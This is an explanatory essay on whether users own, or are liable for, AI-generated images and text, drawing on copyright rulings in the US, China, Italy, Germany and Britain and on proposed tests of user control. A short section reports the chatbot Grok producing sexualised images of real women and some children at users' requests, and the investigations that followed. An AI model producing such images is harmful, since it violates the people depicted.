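Jason Allen's picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Allen told the Copyright Office that he had entered prompts into Midjourney at least 624 times to get the first version. He then corrected flaws in Photoshop and enlarged the picture with another AI program. The Office asked him to exclude from his claim the parts that Midjourney had generated. He declined, and in 2023 the Office refused to register the picture.

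Allen sued in federal court in Colorado in September 2024 (*Allen v. Perlmutter*). The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence* summarises his argument that his prompts were deliberate steps towards a picture he already had in mind, rather than rolls of dice. He had also told the Office that he adjusted the scene, chose which parts to focus on and set the tone of the image, as other artists do. The Office's position is that Midjourney does not treat a prompt as an instruction to produce a particular picture, so in its view Allen kept requesting images until one satisfied him. The court had not decided the case by the start of 2026.

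The US Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter* on March 2, 2026. That case does not settle Allen's, because Stephen Thaler had described his image as the work of a machine alone.

The number of prompts does not show how much control a user had, because a user with a precise goal may need hundreds of corrections, and so may a user whose corrections have no effect. Linklaters' *Copyrightability of AI-Generated Materials and US Copyright Law* quotes the US Copyright Office's view that the time and effort spent revising prompts are irrelevant, which follows from the rule in *Feist* that hard work without originality earns no copyright.

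A tester could check whether the revisions were more than re-rolls by comparing three groups of images with a description of the goal that the user wrote beforehand:

1. many images from the first prompt,
2. many images from the last prompt,
3. the image the user kept.

Suppose raters score how close each image is to the user's goal, from 0 to 10. If images from the first prompt average 3 and those from the last prompt average 7, the revisions made the desired picture more likely, which rerunning the same prompt cannot do. If both prompts average 3 and the image the user kept scores 7, the user got close by selecting from the outputs.

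The experiments by Vafa and colleagues partly support the Office, because random variations of the first prompt produced most of the improvement that people made over five attempts. But Allen made hundreds of attempts, and his choices could have mattered much more if each round built on the image he had picked in the previous one.

Such a test is possible only if the user wrote down a goal. Allen can describe what he had in mind, but he has since seen the finished picture, and his memory of the goal may have shifted to match it.

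A more radical reply is that an author needs no goal. In *Alfred Bell v. Catalda* (1951), an American appeals court remarked that a copyist with bad eyesight, or one startled by thunder, may accidentally produce a variation, then adopt it and copyright it. By analogy, a user could become an author by recognising a good image and keeping it. The Office rejects this "authorship by adoption", which The Illusion of More compares to claiming copyright in something one has found. Unlike the user, the copyist in the 1951 example made the marks by hand. If a court accepted adoption, steerability would hardly matter for authorship, and a record of what the user chose and rejected would matter much more.

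### What a person adds besides prompts

The Office has registered works in which the person's own expression is easier to find. Writer Beware's *Generative AI and Copyrightability* describes one in which the artist gave an image generator a line drawing and a prompt to turn it into a fully rendered picture. The registration covers the parts of the drawing still visible in the output, but not what the model added.

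Attribution methods suit this case better than counting prompts. A tester could remove the drawing, keep the prompt and see which lines disappear. But the rule requires the drawing to be visible in the output, which is a stricter condition than influencing it. A sketch might change the whole composition of an image without leaving a recognisable line, and its author would then have no claim under this rule despite the sketch's large effect.

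In January 2025, the Office also registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image that the head of the software company Invoke had made by regenerating selected areas one after another, about 35 times. The registration covers the selection and arrangement of the parts, not the generated parts themselves. Each edit replaced only the selected area and kept the rest of the picture, which is why about 35 edits earned a registration when 624 prompts had not.

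Direct control over a setting was not enough to get *Suryast* registered. Ankit Sahni gave a program his own photograph, a copy of van Gogh's *The Starry Night* and a number for how strongly to apply the painting's style. The Office refused registration in 2023 because the program, not Sahni, had determined how the style appeared in the picture. A steerability test might have scored that setting well, since raising the number presumably made the style stronger as intended, but the Office was concerned with the brushstrokes, which the number did not specify.

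Canada had registered the same picture with the program listed as a co-author, and a legal clinic is challenging the registration. Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026) reported in July that Canadian music publishers had intervened in the case to argue that only humans can be authors.

### Fourteen minutes in Genoa

"Italian Brainrot" is a cast of AI-generated meme creatures with mock-Italian names. They include a shark in sneakers and a wooden figure with a bat. A French rights company and two creators, from Indonesia and Brazil, asked a court in Genoa to stop the sale of trading cards, figures and sticker albums with the characters. The court refused in an order dated November 6, 2026.

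*Six prompts, 15 minutes, no copyright* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) describes the evidence, based on the news site PPC Land's reading of the order. The creators had submitted a reconstructed ChatGPT session for the main character, with six prompts and a seventh whose result they had discarded, all within about 14 minutes. The judge accepted that the session might have some value as circumstantial evidence, but found it "not an indication of an authorial work as required by the legal framework". An unsigned list of characters and an unproven account of the creative process did not help their case.

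Law 132/2025 amended Italy's copyright act to protect works made with AI if they result from the author's own intellectual work. The judge therefore had to decide whether these creators had shown such work, and their short session seems to have counted against them.

The time spent and the number of prompts are poor measures of what a user contributed. A user can contribute a lot in a few seconds by pasting in a two-page description of a character, or very little in a week of clicking "regenerate". The wording of the six prompts would be better evidence. If a tester reran them many times and the wooden body, the bat and the face kept appearing, but disappeared when the tester removed the corresponding words, the creators would have evidence that they had determined those features. They would still have to show that the features were expression and not ideas.

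The order is interim, so the creators only had to show that they probably had a copyright, and they failed to do that. They also kept a claim of unfair competition for a full trial. Coraggio (2026), in *Il caso degli Italian Brainrot creati con l’AI*, draws the practical lesson that creating something is no longer enough, and creators must also be able to prove their authorship.

*A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (Brumfiel, 2026), a report for NPR, describes a related, ongoing dispute in California between a French startup that represents several young creators and a company that made a hit game with their characters. One of these characters, Tung Tung Sahur, took seven prompts to create. If it is also the main character in the Genoa case, two courts may end up judging the same seven prompts under different laws.

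### Iterative prompting in China

The Beijing Internet Court reached the opposite result in *Li v. Liu* (2023). Li used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make a picture of a young woman, and Liu published it with an article without permission. Li had entered about 150 terms, including a long list of things the picture should not contain, and had set technical parameters. The court held that Li had shown intellectual investment and personal judgment by choosing and ordering the terms, setting the parameters, and adjusting both after seeing the results. It ruled that Li owned the copyright and ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan.

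Li also showed the court how he had generated the picture. He started with one set of prompts and parameters, changed the weight of one component, then changed the random seed, and then added terms such as "shy" and "elegant". Each change produced a different picture, and the last was the one in dispute.

This is close to an experiment. When everything else, including the seed, stays the same, any difference between two pictures must come from the changed words. But it is a single comparison, and the same words might have had a different effect with another seed.

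The demonstration also shows influence more clearly than control, since a harmless rewording might have changed the picture too. Li could control the woman's expression if adding "shy" makes her look shy under most seeds and harmless rewordings do not. The Beijing court did not require such evidence, and the US Copyright Office might not have accepted even a positive result, since "shy" is arguably an idea that the model expressed.

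Chinese courts have since rejected several claims for lack of evidence. In 2025, a court in Zhangjiagang ruled against a designer who had used Midjourney to generate pictures of a butterfly-shaped children's chair. The designer could not reproduce the pictures or provide the original records, and the court found that the prompts did not show enough individual choice. In another case that year, the Beijing Internet Court refused to accept a user's later simulation of the process as a substitute for the original records. But a court in Changshu protected a picture of a heart-shaped balloon on water. Its maker had revised the prompts and then edited the result in Photoshop.

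The requirement for records is sensible because a user who already has the finished picture can search for prompts that produce something similar, so a later reconstruction may contain details that the original prompts lacked. Requiring the user to reproduce the exact picture is harder to justify, because even the real author of a very detailed prompt would fail if the seed were hidden or the model had been updated.

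### Song lyrics and the person who asked for them

A user who wants copyright in an output has a reason to claim control over it. When the question is liability, the parties' interests reverse, and a company accused of infringement has a reason to agree that the user was in control.

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of them in response to simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were. OpenAI argued that its models store no copies of particular texts, and that users are responsible for the outputs because the outputs result from their prompts.

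The Munich Regional Court rejected both arguments on November 11, 2025. It held that the models contained the lyrics in a form that counts as copying, and that OpenAI, not the user, was responsible for the outputs. OpenAI had chosen the training data, trained the models and operated them. Because the prompts were simple, the court found that the models had the decisive influence on the outputs. It left open the possibility of a different result where a user provokes an output. Incomplete lyrics and lyrics with errors also counted as infringements, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Smackdown by a German Court Hints at What's Next for AI*.

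The ruling was open to appeal, and OpenAI said it disagreed and was considering its next steps. Canella Camaiora's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* calls the ruling the first European decision on copyright and generative AI. In July 2026 a German court also ruled against the AI music company Suno, and that ruling was open to appeal too. According to Copyhype, first-hand reports suggest the court held that outputs available in Germany can infringe copyright there.

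The Munich judges came close to using surprisal. To establish that the models had memorised the lyrics, they compared the outputs with the originals and reasoned that the texts were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. A model never trained on the lyrics would have assigned them a tiny probability, which the judges did not calculate and hardly needed to.

A tester could also measure their distinction between simple and provoking prompts by recording how much of the protected text the prompt contains, how likely the model is to reproduce the rest, and how many attempts it took. When a prompt gives only a song's title and the model outputs the whole song, the model determines nearly all of the content. Much more of the result depends on the user if they paste in three verses and try 10,000 times to get the fourth.

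The number of attempts needs a further piece of information, namely how often ordinary users send such prompts:

expected copies = sum over all prompts of (number of times users send the prompt × probability of a copy each time)

Suppose a simple request leads to a copied article only once in 10,000 replies. One person would have to send it about 10,000 times, on average, to get a copy. But if users send it five million times in total, the company can expect to produce about 500 copies. A strange prompt that works every time produces only one copy if one person sends it once.

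*The New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023 and submitted long passages of its articles that the company's models had reproduced. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had provoked these outputs, needing tens of thousands of attempts and using deceptive prompts that broke the terms of use. The Decoder's *AI and copyright* describes the question for the court as whether the newspaper obtained the copies within those terms or deliberately provoked a technical error. Even if OpenAI is right about the attempts, they are relevant mainly to how often such copying occurs, because a model that can reproduce a text word for word must have received it somehow, regardless of who wrote the prompt.

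### Other companies that pointed to the user

*Getty Images v Stability AI*, decided in London a week before the Munich ruling, was partly about images generated by Stable Diffusion that carried imitations of Getty's watermarks. Stability AI argued that users controlled the output through their prompts and were responsible for it. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith disagreed, because the company that trained the model controlled the training images and could have filtered out those with watermarks. She found that Stability had infringed trade marks, but described her findings as historic and extremely limited in scope.

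Some of Getty's test prompts repeated the captions of its own photographs, and Stability called such prompts contrived. The judge therefore had to consider whether real users in Britain would have seen the watermarks, not just whether an expert could produce them. This is the same problem of weighting prompts by actual use, though the judgment contains no such calculation.

Around the turn of 2026, the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people after many users of the social network X asked it to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops Grok, wrote that anyone who used it to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded such content. But in January 2026, Britain's Ofcom and the European Commission opened formal investigations into X, and California's attorney general opened one into xAI.

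The users determined much of the image by choosing the person, supplying the photograph and asking for the change. In most cases the image would not exist without their request, but it also would not exist if the company had blocked such requests. Removing either cause removes the image, as with the two instructions that put "GARDEN" in capitals, so measurement by removal gives the user and the company 100 percent each.

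In January the company limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, then announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. A tester who sent the same requests before and after these changes could estimate how many of the images had depended on the earlier policy, since the users and their intentions would be the same in both tests. A large drop would show that the company could have prevented the images, which matters for its duties regardless of how much blame the users deserve.

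Some laws give the user and the platform separate duties instead of dividing responsibility between them. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. A user can be guilty of publishing a picture and a platform can be liable for failing to remove it, and neither's liability reduces the other's.

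### What counted as evidence

The decisions gave weight to quite different facts:

| Decision | Effort | Predictability | Source of the content | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Copyright Office, 2025 | irrelevant in itself | variation counts against the user | protects human work visible in the output | examines each case separately |
| Beijing Internet Court, 2023 | choices and revisions count for the user | changed pictures show the effect of the user's choices | prompts and settings come from the user | accepted a step-by-step demonstration |
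| Genoa, 2026 | a session of about 14 minutes did not help | no reported role | authorship not shown | found a reconstructed session insufficient |
| Munich, 2025 | simple prompts count against the company | coincidence ruled out | company chose the training data | compared outputs with the original lyrics |

The numbers in these cases are counts of prompts, minutes and edits. Parties can easily verify these counts from a log without agreeing on a model or a baseline, but the counts are only loosely connected with control, as the 35 edits and the 624 prompts show. None of the courts or copyright offices calculated a variance share, a human contribution ratio or a steerability score.

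Opposing parties would probably object in court to expert evidence based on the measurements described earlier, because a party can choose the baseline that suits it and its opponent may have no access to the model version or the system prompt. Element counts from repeated runs seem the most promising evidence, because a judge can look at the pictures and see whether an element, such as the bat, is there.

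### No author, but still someone liable

A user can have too little control over an output to be its author and still be liable for copyright infringement, because authorship depends on who created the expression and liability depends on who made or published the copy. In the United States, a person can infringe copyright without intending to.

Suppose someone asks an image generator for "a video game plumber", gets a close copy of a famous character and prints it on T-shirts. The prompt did not name the character, and most of the details came from the model. Under the Copyright Office's approach, the seller has no copyright in the picture. The character's owner can still sue the seller for making and selling the shirts. Whether the owner can also sue the AI company is a separate question, and a judgment against either the seller or the company does not by itself clear the other.

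The comparison that judges choose also affects the result. The Copyright Office likens a model to a commissioned artist, which makes the user a client rather than the author. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings*, a 2008 case about television recordings stored on a cable company's computers, an American appeals court likened the system to a video recorder and held that the customer who pressed the button made the copy. If a court applied both comparisons to one prompt, the user would be responsible for any infringing copy in the output without being the output's author. The Munich court did not treat the user as the one who made the copy, because the model, unlike a video recorder, already contained the songs.

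Companies' contracts suggest the same conclusion as the American comparisons. OpenAI's terms of use have assigned to users whatever rights the company has in an output, "if any", and have made users responsible for ensuring that the content breaks no law. A contract can settle which party to it owns a right, but it cannot create a copyright that the law does not recognise, or prevent a songwriter who never signed it from suing the company.
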